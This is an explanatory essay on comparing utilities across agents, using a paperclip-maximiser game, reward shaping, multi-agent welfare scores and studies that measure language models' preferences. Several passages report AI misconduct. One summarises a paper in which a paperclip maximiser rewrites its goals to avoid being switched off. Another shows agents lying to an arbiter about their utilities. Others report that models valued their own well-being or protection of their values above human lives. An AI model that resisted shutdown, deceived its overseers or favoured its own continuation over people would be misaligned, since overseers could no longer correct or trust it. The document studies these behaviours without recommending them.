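| Mean difference | u(x) / Δ, where Δ is the average gap in utility between two different options |
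| Variance | [u(x) − μ] / σ, where σ² is the average of [u(y) − μ]² over all options y |
| Random dictator | u(x) / (M − r), where r is the agent's average utility if one agent, drawn at random, chose for everybody |

If agent j has probability pⱼ of being drawn and would choose option dⱼ, then r = p₁u(d₁) + p₂u(d₂) + …, with one term for each agent.

Each rule divides an agent's utilities by the agent's *spread*, a measure of how far apart the options are for that agent. Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the change of scale cancels out. Some rules also subtract a constant, but this doesn't affect which option has the largest total. If humanity's utility is linear in lives, the exchange weight w in the paperclip game is humanity's spread divided by the agent's.

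The four original outcomes give humanity zero, one, two or three billion lives and the agent zero, one, two or three paperclips. The two spreads are therefore equal under the first five rules, for example 3 under max-min and 1.5 under max-mean. They are also both 1.5 under the random dictator rule if each side is equally likely to be drawn. Every rule then equates one paperclip with a billion lives and selects CC.

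The first five rules always agree when two utility functions take the same numerical values in a different order, as Stuart Armstrong (2017) notes in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*. The random dictator rule can differ from them, because under it an agent's spread also depends on what the other agents would choose. Armstrong considered one person who is unsure which of two sets of values is hers. She can treat this as having one set of values and being unsure which option leads to which result, a kind of uncertainty she already knows how to handle. One reader suspected that his argument reached its conclusion without enough to support it. Humanity and the paperclip agent aren't unsure of their values, so for them the agreement between the rules doesn't show that three paperclips matter as much as three billion lives.

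Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the spread that most of the rules set equal across agents as a willingness to pay, measured in utility. Under max-min, the spread is the most an agent would give up to take control from a nemesis that would otherwise choose the worst option for it. Under max-mean, it is the most the agent would give up to take control from a process that chooses at random, and under mean-min, the most it would give up to have the random process replace the nemesis. Under the mean difference, it is what the agent would give up to exchange the worse of two randomly drawn options for the better. Armstrong couldn't fit variance into this scheme, but the random dictator rule, which he proposed later that year, does fit. Its spread is what an agent would give up to make every choice itself instead of entering the draw.

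A reader asked what it means to "pay" utility. Another answered that it means accepting something bad outside the game, so humanity would presumably give up lives and the agent would give up paperclips. Each rule then treats the most that humanity would give up as equal to the most that the agent would give up, but their willingness to give these things up doesn't show that the two amounts are equal.

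### Hausman's argument about zero-to-one

Defenders of the zero-to-one rule usually say that it is fair. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman gave a different argument for it, which *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarizes on the Effective Altruism Forum. (A language model wrote the summary, and Hausman has called it accurate.) Hausman started from the theory that a person's welfare is just the extent to which her preferences are satisfied. On that theory, if Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own ranking, neither has any preferences satisfied, so their welfare is equal. Anyone who says that Jill's worst outcome is worse than Ira's must be judging by something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

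The same argument applies to the top of the ranking. Suppose Ira and Jill both have everything they want, but somebody claims that Ira is better off. Now suppose Jill's preferences change to match Ira's, and she still has everything she wants. She must now be as well off as Ira, so if the claim is true, her welfare has risen. But her preferences were completely satisfied both before and after the change, so her welfare has not risen. Hausman concluded that everyone at the top is equally well off, and so is everyone at the bottom. Each person's attitudes to gambles then determine every position in between.

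A ranking of outcomes without preferences over gambles would not be enough to locate an outcome on a person's scale, because the number of better and worse alternatives depends on how finely one divides them. Hausman's rule also requires preferences with a top and a bottom. If a person's utility has no upper limit, every outcome is infinitely far from the top.

This is a problem for the paperclip agent, because a utility function that is linear in paperclips has no maximum unless something limits their number. Suppose its universe can hold at most 10⁴⁰ paperclips. The two paperclips it gets from CC then put it almost exactly at the bottom of its scale. If the limit were ten times as high, each paperclip would count for a tenth as much. Hausman accepted a similar consequence for people. His rule uses a person's ranking of everything she has conceived of, so if two people are in the same position,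 the one who is better at imagining bliss counts as worse off.

Hausman thought that the zero-to-one rule was the only rule available to the preference theory for comparing people, and that its results were ethically implausible, so he took the argument as a reason to reject the theory. One reader of the summary objected that the rule seems to make a bacterium's progress from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

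Ruth Weintraub replied to Hausman in 1996, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*. She argued that he had not shown that the zero-to-one rule is the only possible one. She also thought that if a theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too. Greaves and Lederman's suggestion about the strength of desires would give a preference theorist another reply to Hausman, since Ira and Jill could both have everything they want while Jill wanted it more.

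### The case for variance

Many people find the zero-to-one rule arbitrary. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make her utilities add up to 1, which amounts to the mean-min rule when everyone faces the same number of options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, reply that some rules are better than others at giving everyone an equal say, and they prefer the rule that equalizes variance.

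They think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people, but they focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She could add up how strongly each theory recommends an option, weighted by how much she believes the theory. However, there is no common unit for comparing the strength of these recommendations, just as there is none for comparing the preferences of players in a game. Without one, a theory she hardly believes could outweigh all the others if the stakes are enormous on its own scale.

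In their example against zero-to-one, a woman called Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Zero-to-one makes the lie as bad on the second theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the first. Her family's lives are such a small part of that range that the 1% outweighs them.

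Variance reduces this effect because it takes account of all the options. The theory about lying classes nearly every option as either allowed or forbidden, so its standard deviation σ is large compared with its range. Most options lie close together on the utilitarian theory and only a few are extreme, so its σ is small compared with its range. Dividing by σ therefore gives the utilitarian theory more influence than dividing by the range would.

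Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments. The first treats an agent's utilities as a point in space. Humanity's utilities for CC, CD, DC and DD give the point (2, 0, 3, 1). An agent that was indifferent between all four would have no influence on the choice, and the nearest such agent to humanity is at (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The distance between these points is

√(0.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = √5.

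In general, the distance is σ times the square root of the number of options. If an equal say means an equal distance from indifference, every agent should have the same σ and so the same variance. This conclusion assumes Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest of the four differences, the same argument supports max-min. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right measure.

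Their second argument comes from the theory of voting. Suppose many theories already influence a decision, and someone adds a tiny amount of belief in one more. The chance that the new theory tips the decision from B to A is proportional to how much better A is on that theory. If it does, the gain on that theory is the same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging the squares over all pairs of options gives twice the variance. So giving every theory the same expected gain means giving every theory the same variance. Counting only the chance of tipping the decision would lead to the mean difference rule.

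The principle of equal say concerns influence, which is different from welfare. If the arbiter treated humanity as a single player, normalizing by variance would give one paperclip agent as much influence as four billion patients. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, even in its original setting, the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the decision-maker believes in.

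### A fifth outcome

The rules stop agreeing when the options change, for example when we add an outcome E = (10, 0), in which a new treatment saves ten billion people, many of them not yet born, and the agent gets no paperclips.

| Rule | Humanity's spread | Agent's spread | w | Total for CC | Total for CD | Total for E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 10 | 3 | 3.33 | 8.67 | 10 | 10 | CD and E tie |
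| Max-mean | 6.8 | 1.8 | 3.78 | 9.56 | 11.33 | 10 | CD |
| Mean difference | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.75 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 10 | E |
| Variance | 3.54 | 1.17 | 3.04 | 8.08 | 9.12 | 10 | E |
| Random dictator (equal chances) | 5 | 1.5 | 3.33 | 8.67 | 10 | 10 | CD and E tie |

In the max-mean row, each side's spread is its best outcome minus its average. The five outcomes save 16 billion people in total, an average of 3.2 billion, and the best saves 10 billion, so humanity's spread is 6.8 billion. The outcomes give the agent six paperclips in total, an average of 1.2, and the best gives it three, so its spread is 1.8. Dividing 6.8 billion by 1.8 gives about 3.78 billion lives per paperclip. CD, with three paperclips and nobody cured, therefore totals about 11.33 billion, more than E's 10 billion.

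Adding E changes how the old options compare, which is stranger than a new option winning. Every rule now puts CD above CC, although neither outcome has changed and the agent likes E no better than DC. Humanity has so much to gain from E, which would save ten billion people, that a billion lives becomes a smaller share of its utility range, and each paperclip counts for more by comparison. If the treatment then failed and the arbiter kept the same scales, she would choose CD, and humanity would lose the two billion people it would have saved if E had never been an option.

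She could instead calculate the scales afresh for each menu, but her choices may then go in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three moral theories and three options. Suppose she has 40% belief in a theory that ranks the options C, B, A from best to worst, 30% in one that ranks them A, C, B, and 30% in one that ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, every theory puts one at the top of its scale and the other at the bottom, so she picks the option with more belief behind it. She picks B over A by 70% to 30%, C over B by 70% to 30%, and A over C by 60% to 40%.

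Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scales once, using every menu the person might face, weighted by how likely she originally thought each one. This avoids the circle and lets a theory treat some decisions as more important than others. They admit that it is also much harder, because few people know where three billion lives fall in the distribution of everything that might ever happen. They reply that they are describing the correct choice, not a method for finding it. An arbiter between humanity and the agent would also need one set of probabilities for both.

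### Copies and irrelevant details

Armstrong worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he was less impressed by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* he listed conditions that a good rule might satisfy. The first five rules all meet the basic ones. They normalise each utility function separately, ignore how someone labels the options, and respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. They differ on four others:

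- *Utility reflection*: reversing all of an agent's preferences does not change its spread.
- *Cloning indifference*: if two options have the same utility as each other for every agent, removing one of them makes no difference.
- *Weak irrelevance*: suppose the arbiter will observe one of two things before choosing, and nobody cares which. Ruling one of them out makes no difference.
- *Strong irrelevance*: the same is true when she might also observe some third thing.

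| Rule | Which of the four it fails |
|---|---|
| Max-min | None |
| Max-mean | Reflection and cloning |
| Mean-min | Reflection and cloning |
| Mean difference | Cloning and both kinds of irrelevance |
| Variance | Cloning and strong irrelevance |

The five-outcome game shows why max-mean fails reflection. The paperclip maximiser's spread is 1.8, but an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would have a spread of 1.2, so each paperclip would count for 1.5 times as much.

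Duplicate outcomes can cause more trouble by making the variance and max-mean rules swap their choices. Suppose the arbiter lists E twice, under two names. Under the variance rule, humanity's spread rises to 4.11 and the agent's falls slightly to 1.15, so w becomes 3.56. CD now totals 10.68 and beats E. Under max-mean, w falls to 2.83 and E beats CD.

The last condition concerns details that nobody cares about. Suppose the arbiter will face one of two choices, with equal probability. One matters only to humanity and the other only to the agent. In each, the side that cares gets either 1 or 0. Each of the arbiter's options is a plan covering both cases, and the two sides have equal spreads under all five rules. Now suppose that in the agent's case she will first see whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal probability. This gives her more plans, because her choice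 can depend on the star's color. Many of these plans give the agent a middling result, so its standard deviation falls and its weight under the variance rule rises by 41%. Its weight under max-min and max-mean does not change.

In a fuller post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls this failure a big worry, because nobody can then safely leave out irrelevant details. He was surprised that max-min, which he calls the "dumbest" of the rules, had the best formal properties. But he found it odd that an agent's worst option should matter, and suspected that this would invite extortion. His suspicion holds in the paperclip game. Replace E with an outcome F = (−4, 0), in which four billion healthy people die and the agent gets nothing. Neither side wants F, but it increases humanity's range from 3 to 7, so w becomes 7/3, and max-min selects CD, with a total of 7, over CC, with 6.67.

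### The random dictator rule

Armstrong proposed the random dictator rule in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) to keep the advantages of max-mean without its dependence on how the options are listed. No dictator would choose F, so F has no effect on the scales. Copies of E have no effect either, because when humanity is dictator, each side's utility is the same whichever copy humanity picks.

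Armstrong conceded that the rule has a different flaw. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of being dictator and the agent a 10% chance. In the original game, the draw gives humanity 2.7 billion lives on average, 0.3 billion below its best outcome. The agent gets 0.3 paperclips on average, 2.7 below its best. Humanity's spread is therefore a ninth of the agent's, so a billion lives already counts for nine times as much as a paperclip. The rule then multiplies each side's normalised utility by its probability, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1. The same thing happens when several agents want similar things, because each does well when another is dictator. Armstrong considered some obvious repairs, but they made the result jump at certain probabilities, and he wasn't sure how much the problem mattered.

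### New information and impossible wishes

In a comment on the random dictator rule, Wei Dai asked what happens when somebody sets the scales before learning how large the universe is. Far more is at stake in a large universe under total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much happiness as possible. A person who initially gives this view moderate weight will devote nearly all her efforts to it if the universe turns out larger than she expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller.

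The paperclip game can produce the same swing. Suppose everyone thinks a unit of substance S has a 1% chance of making 10,000 paperclips and a 99% chance of making one, for an average of about 101. If the arbiter sets the scales now, about 101 paperclips count as much as a billion lives, and she chooses CC among the four original outcomes. If she later learns that a unit makes one paperclip, a billion lives count about 101 times as much as that paperclip, so she switches to DC. If she learns that it makes 10,000, she switches to CD.

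Armstrong suggested setting the scales separately for each possible size of the universe. He acknowledged that the separate results would no longer average out to the original one, and he did not find an obvious improvement. In the paperclip game, separate scales would keep the arbiter at CC whatever she learned. But letting her choice change may be good when the two sides are different agents. A plan to choose DC if S makes few paperclips and CD if it makes many would, on average, save 2.97 billion people and make 300 paperclips, compared with two billion people and about 202 paperclips under CC. If both utilities are linear, each side would prefer the plan before learning how many paperclips S makes, although one of them is bound to regret it afterwards.

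Wishes that will never come true can also distort the scales, a worry that came up in an online discussion in 2025. Suppose two women share 100 sacks of food, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she gets. One of them could also trade all 100 sacks for an elephant, which would give her a utility of 40. Her utilities run from 0 to 40 and her neighbour's from 0 to 10, so under max-min her utility from food counts for a quarter as much. The largest total then comes from giving her about 6 sacks and her neighbour about 94. Wanting the elephant, which she doesn't get, leaves her with much less food. The random dictator rule gives the same result, since she would trade the food for the elephant if she were dictator.

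The arbiter could ignore options she won't choose, but if she knows exactly what she will do, that leaves only one option and no spread to measure. A commenter on Armstrong's fuller post proposed making an extra dollar count equally for everyone instead. This would help the woman who wants the elephant, because at equal shares another sack of food adds as much to her utility as to her neighbour's. But the commenter then noticed that people who receive less money usually get more utility from each extra dollar, so the rule would shrink their scale further and give them still less, until they had nothing.

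### Lying about utilities and changing them

All these calculations assume that the arbiter knows each agent's true utilities. Armstrong notes that under any of the rules, an agent can sometimes do better by lying. Suppose the arbiter uses variance in the original game, and the paperclip agent claims that CC is worth 1 to it instead of 2. Its reported utilities for CC, CD, DC and DD are then 1, 3, 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 1.09, compared with 1.12 for humanity's, so w is about 1.03. The totals are 3.03 for CC, 3.08 for CD, 3 for DC and 2.03 for DD. The arbiter therefore chooses CD, and the agent gets three paperclips instead of two.

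Humanity can tell the same lie. If it lies alone, the arbiter chooses DC. If both lie, CD and DC tie at 3 while CC has only 2, and a coin toss between them gives each side 1.5 on average. Each side therefore gets 3 for lying alone, 2 if both are honest, 1.5 if both lie and 0 for being honest alone. These payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma, the problem the arbiter was supposed to solve.

The same lie would backfire under max-mean. The agent's spread would grow from 1.5 to 1.75, w would fall to 0.86, and the arbiter would choose DC. To gain by lying, an agent therefore needs to know which rule the arbiter uses and roughly what the others will report. Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance resists some kinds of lying when an agent does not know the other utilities, though Armstrong says he did not fully understand the result.

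An agent might also change its preferences instead of lying about them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would not believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it makes its code easier to read, so that people can see the change is real, and gives itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail.

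Miller and colleagues think that three conditions account for most such changes to an agent's utility function. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function. It must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to at least partly observe its new utility function.

Suppose that humanity moves first in the paperclip game and can inspect the agent's code. Both sides defect, and the agent gets one paperclip. But if the agent, before humanity moves, gives itself a penalty worth 1.5 paperclips for betraying a side that has cooperated, then betrayal is worth 1.5 to it and cooperation is worth 2. Humanity can see this and cooperates, so the agent gets two paperclips. The change would not help if both sides moved at once, as in Yudkowsky's version, because humanity would still do better by defecting.

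Self-modification makes the arbiter's problem worse. An agent that wanted CD could rewrite itself so that CC really was worth only 1 to it, and then report its utilities truthfully, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help. The arbiter could insist on using the agent's original preferences, but she would have to find out what they were.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues accept that such combinations are possible, but not in every environment. They expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal. An agent with a few serious rivals would change its goal somewhat, and agents in fierce competition would end up with almost the same utility function, one suited to bargaining and survival. This is speculative, since it assumes that agents can rewrite themselves precisely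 and that others can tell when they have. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser meets humanity only once, and his story gives humanity no way to inspect it, so it has no reason of this kind to want anything but paperclips.

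## Rewards in AI systems and values measured from them, 1999 to 2026

The paperclip agent's utility function is part of its definition, but engineers who build real learning systems rarely write down a utility for every complete outcome. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts in steps and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total of its rewards is the *return*. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to make the average return as large as possible.

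Utility corresponds to the return rather than to individual rewards. A system that maximises its average return ranks gambles between whole episodes as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes, so a designer can add a constant to every return without changing the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the system can affect how long an episode lasts.

Suppose a system runs a paperclip machine and receives a reward of 1 per paperclip. On the fast setting, the machine makes three paperclips in one step and then jams, which ends the episode. On the slow setting, it makes one paperclip per step for two steps, until the wire runs out.

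| Change | Return, fast setting | Return, slow setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | Fast |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 30 | 20 | Fast |
| Add 2 to every return | 5 | 4 | Fast |
| Add 2 to every reward | 5 | 6 | Slow |

In the last row, the best policy makes two paperclips instead of three, because it collects the extra 2 twice. Subtracting a constant from every reward favours short episodes instead. If every episode lasted two steps, with the jammed machine idle for the second, the constant would add 4 to both returns and would not change which policy is best.

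Designers often want to add rewards, for example for progress on an unfinished task. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions leave the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state a number, Φ, and adds Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move. Over an episode, the intermediate numbers cancel and leave only Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is 5 after the first slow paperclip and 0 at the start and end, the slow setting earns 5 extra on its first step and loses 5 on its second, so the returns are still 3 and 2. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the addition is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). These additions and positive linear changes of scale are the only changes that preserve the best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*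 (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

### Scoring a group of learners

Researchers who train several systems together need a way to judge the group's result, and in studies of social dilemmas they often add up the members' returns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains when this raises no difficulty. With only one learner, the sum is its own return. When several learners receive the same reward, the outcome with the largest sum is also the one each of them prefers. When their rewards differ, adding them up requires a judgement about how much each learner's reward should count.

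Suppose a researcher trains two harvesting robots by two methods. Method A leads to returns of 8 for the first robot and 2 for the second, and method B leads to 4 and 5. The researcher then multiplies all of the second robot's rewards by ten. Its best policy is the same as before, because every return it could earn is ten times as large. (A tenfold reward can upset a learning algorithm in practice, but the policy it is looking for does not change.)

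| Group score | A: (8, 2) | B: (4, 5) | Better method | A: (8, 20) | B: (4, 50) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | A | 28 | 54 | B |
| Product | 16 | 20 | B | 160 | 200 | B |
| Lowest return | 2 | 4 | B | 8 | 4 | A |

Anyone scoring by the sum would now recommend method B instead of A, although each robot behaves as it did before. Scoring by the lowest return now favours A instead of B. The product still favours B, but adding a constant to one robot's returns can change that result. If the researcher adds 10 to each of the second robot's original returns, the pairs become (8, 12) and (4, 15), and the products, 96 and 60, favour A. The sums, 20 and 19, still favour A, as they did with the original returns. A score based on the product therefore needs a meaningful zero for each agent, while a score based on the sum needs a common unit.

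All three scores belong to one family, which *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses for learners with several objectives. For n positive returns x₁, …, xₙ, the score is

[(x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean of the agents' returns is their average, which ranks outcomes the same way as their sum. As p falls to 0, it approaches the nth root of the product of the n agents' returns, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest return. The choice of p determines how much extra weight the worst-off agent gets, but it does not put the agents' rewards in the same unit.

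Other recent papers add up agents' utilities only where they can justify a common unit. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), on traffic control, allows a weighted sum when all the agents' costs are on one scale, such as money. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers how to divide cuts in the electricity that producers, including households, may export. It finds a common unit hard to justify for households without detailed measurements of what energy is worth to each customer.

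*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) avoids the simple total because a group can have a high total even if one agent does all the work or some agents are eliminated. It instead uses a weighted sum of productivity and survival rate, minus a weighted penalty for conflict, with a minimum of zero. An observer can measure all three quantities without knowing what any agent wants, but must still decide how much conflict a given gain in productivity is worth.

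### A score that survives rescaling

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) tries to repair the *price of anarchy*, which is the best possible group score divided by the score at the worst equilibrium. It measures how much a group loses when each member looks after itself. In the original paperclip game, the largest sum of payoffs is 4, at CC, and the sum at the only equilibrium, DD, is 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. If the agent's payoffs are ten times as large, the largest sum is 30, at CD, and the sum at DD is 11. The price of anarchy rises to about 2.7, although the players and their choices are the same.

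The repair assumes that a group score should depend only on the individual payoffs. The designer states which comparisons between agents she trusts, and the score must rank outcomes the same way after any change of scale that preserves those comparisons. According to *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), this requirement almost completely determines the score's form. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes the choice of comparisons as a statement about how well the designer knows the agents' true preferences.

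*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* cites a theorem, due to Amartya Sen and others, that limits a designer who trusts no comparisons between agents' utilities. If each agent's zero and unit are both arbitrary, no continuous score can satisfy the usual conditions, such as ranking one outcome above another when every agent prefers it. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* avoids this problem by giving each agent a baseline, called a reservation cost, and measuring how much the agent saves compared with it. If only the ratios of an agent's savings are meaningful, the designer can add up the logarithms of the savings, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their product.

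*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* gives an example in which rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy based on the sum of utilities but not the one based on their product. The same is true of the paperclip game. If the baseline is an outcome in which all of substance S is lost, the product is 4 at CC and 1 at DD, so the price is 4. Multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten makes the products 40 and 10, and the price is still 4. The baseline cannot be DD, because the product there would be zero and the price would be undefined.

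The repaired score is reliable for comparing CC with DD, but DC scores 3 × 0 = 0, as if all of S had been lost, even though three billion people recover. An outcome scores zero whenever one player gets nothing above its baseline, whatever that player wants.

### Reading utilities from a language model

A researcher who trains harvesting robots knows what reward they receive. Language models are harder to describe because their makers train them on text and then adjust them with rewards based on human judgements. Those rewards need not match the preferences the finished model expresses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore tried to recover a model's utility function from its choices.

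They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. The results were frequencies, such as a model choosing outcome x over outcome y 84% of the time.

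To turn frequencies into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = F[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where F is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the two variances add up to 1, a frequency of 84% means that the average utilities differ by about 1. Multiplying every μ and σ by ten changes none of the probabilities, and neither does adding a constant to every μ. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for utilities measured by gambles.

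This method infers the size of the gap between two utilities from how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred it from the risks an agent would take. If a model preferred DC to CC and CC to DD every time, its choices among these three outcomes could not show which preference was stronger. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the utilities against gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The fitted utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models than in smaller ones.

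Larger models were also more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that such models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

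### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities of saving various numbers of people from each country. They then fitted a curve for each country X,

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X,

where N is the number of people. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from a hundred to a thousand. They left out cases where the curve fitted badly.

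An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same a, the rate is

American lives per Japanese life = e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a).

With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of about ten to one, and a gap of 0.7 gives about two to one. Fairly small changes in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large changes in the rate. If the curves have different values of a, the rate also depends on the number of lives.

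Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers noted that the model might deny favouring any country if asked directly.

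### How the question affects the answer

The model is asked which state of the world it prefers, and its answer may not match whom it would save. One early reader pointed out that saying someone was saved also implies that they were in danger. If an American was saved from malaria, then an American had malaria, which is unusual and might signal an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer that a Nigerian was saved from malaria without valuing the American less. The original experiment mentioned only terminal illness, so the problem would be smaller there.

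The reader then reran the researchers' code with prompts that stated what happened to both groups, so that saving one group clearly meant letting the other die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. One of the original researchers replied that the new prompts described different states of the world, so the utilities need not match the earlier ones. He also said that the rates came much closer to one when a model could reason before answering. His replies defend the claim that a model's answers are coherent, but they make it harder to claim that GPT-4o trades lives at a single rate.

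The order of the options can also affect which outcome a model chooses. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when only two letters are allowed as answers. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. Their interpretation is plausible, but a model that had not understood the question might also keep choosing the same letter.

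In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose the middle option for every pair. When they removed that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. They concluded that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

That result weakens the claim of a deep bias, but a forced answer can still be informative. Someone who says that two pens are equally good may always pick the blue one when forced to choose. If this is only a tie-breaker, he should switch when the choice is between one blue pen and two red ones. Such a tie-breaker cannot explain a rate of ten to one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, so their experiment does not show what would have happened to the ten-to-one rate.

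### The same model in different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured were stable across seven languages, altered punctuation, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. Each model chose between two outcomes at a time, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could reason briefly before answering.

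The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of them changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, preventing a change to an AI's own values ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

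Exchange rates varied more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. This factor was 1.69 for the smallest model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratio between the utilities of human lives and a fixed sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

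These ratios are not quite the same as the rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. If saving one person has twice the utility of saving another, we can conclude that the first is worth two of the second only if utility is proportional to the number of people. A ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, which may explain why the ratios for some pairs varied by a factor of more than thirty. The typical figure is better evidence, and it shows that an order can be stable even when the rates are not. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects.

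### Later models

In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. The pattern found in GPT-4o did not hold generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued lives in Nigeria, its highest-ranked country, only 33% above lives in France, its lowest. DeepSeek V3.2 also valued lives fairly equally but ranked Americans highest.

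The results also depended on the measure. When arctotherium asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about saving people from terminal illness, it valued white people far below every other racial group. When the questions were about years of healthy life, it valued them about half as much as the others. When they were about deaths, it valued them above Middle Easterners, although many of its answers were unusable. GPT-5 valued lives in different countries almost equally when asked about deaths, but this can't be compared with GPT-4o's results for terminal illness because arctotherium ran out of money before testing GPT-5 on those questions. The blogger also could not afford to let the models reason before answering. The results are useful mainly as a warning against treating one model's rates as typical.

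*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that newer models answer this kind of question consistently. It fitted utilities over religions, animals, countries and policies for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, and at least 89% for every combination of model and topic. But the paper also reports that these preferences fail to work as incentives for the models' behaviour. Utilities that accurately predict a model's answers are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

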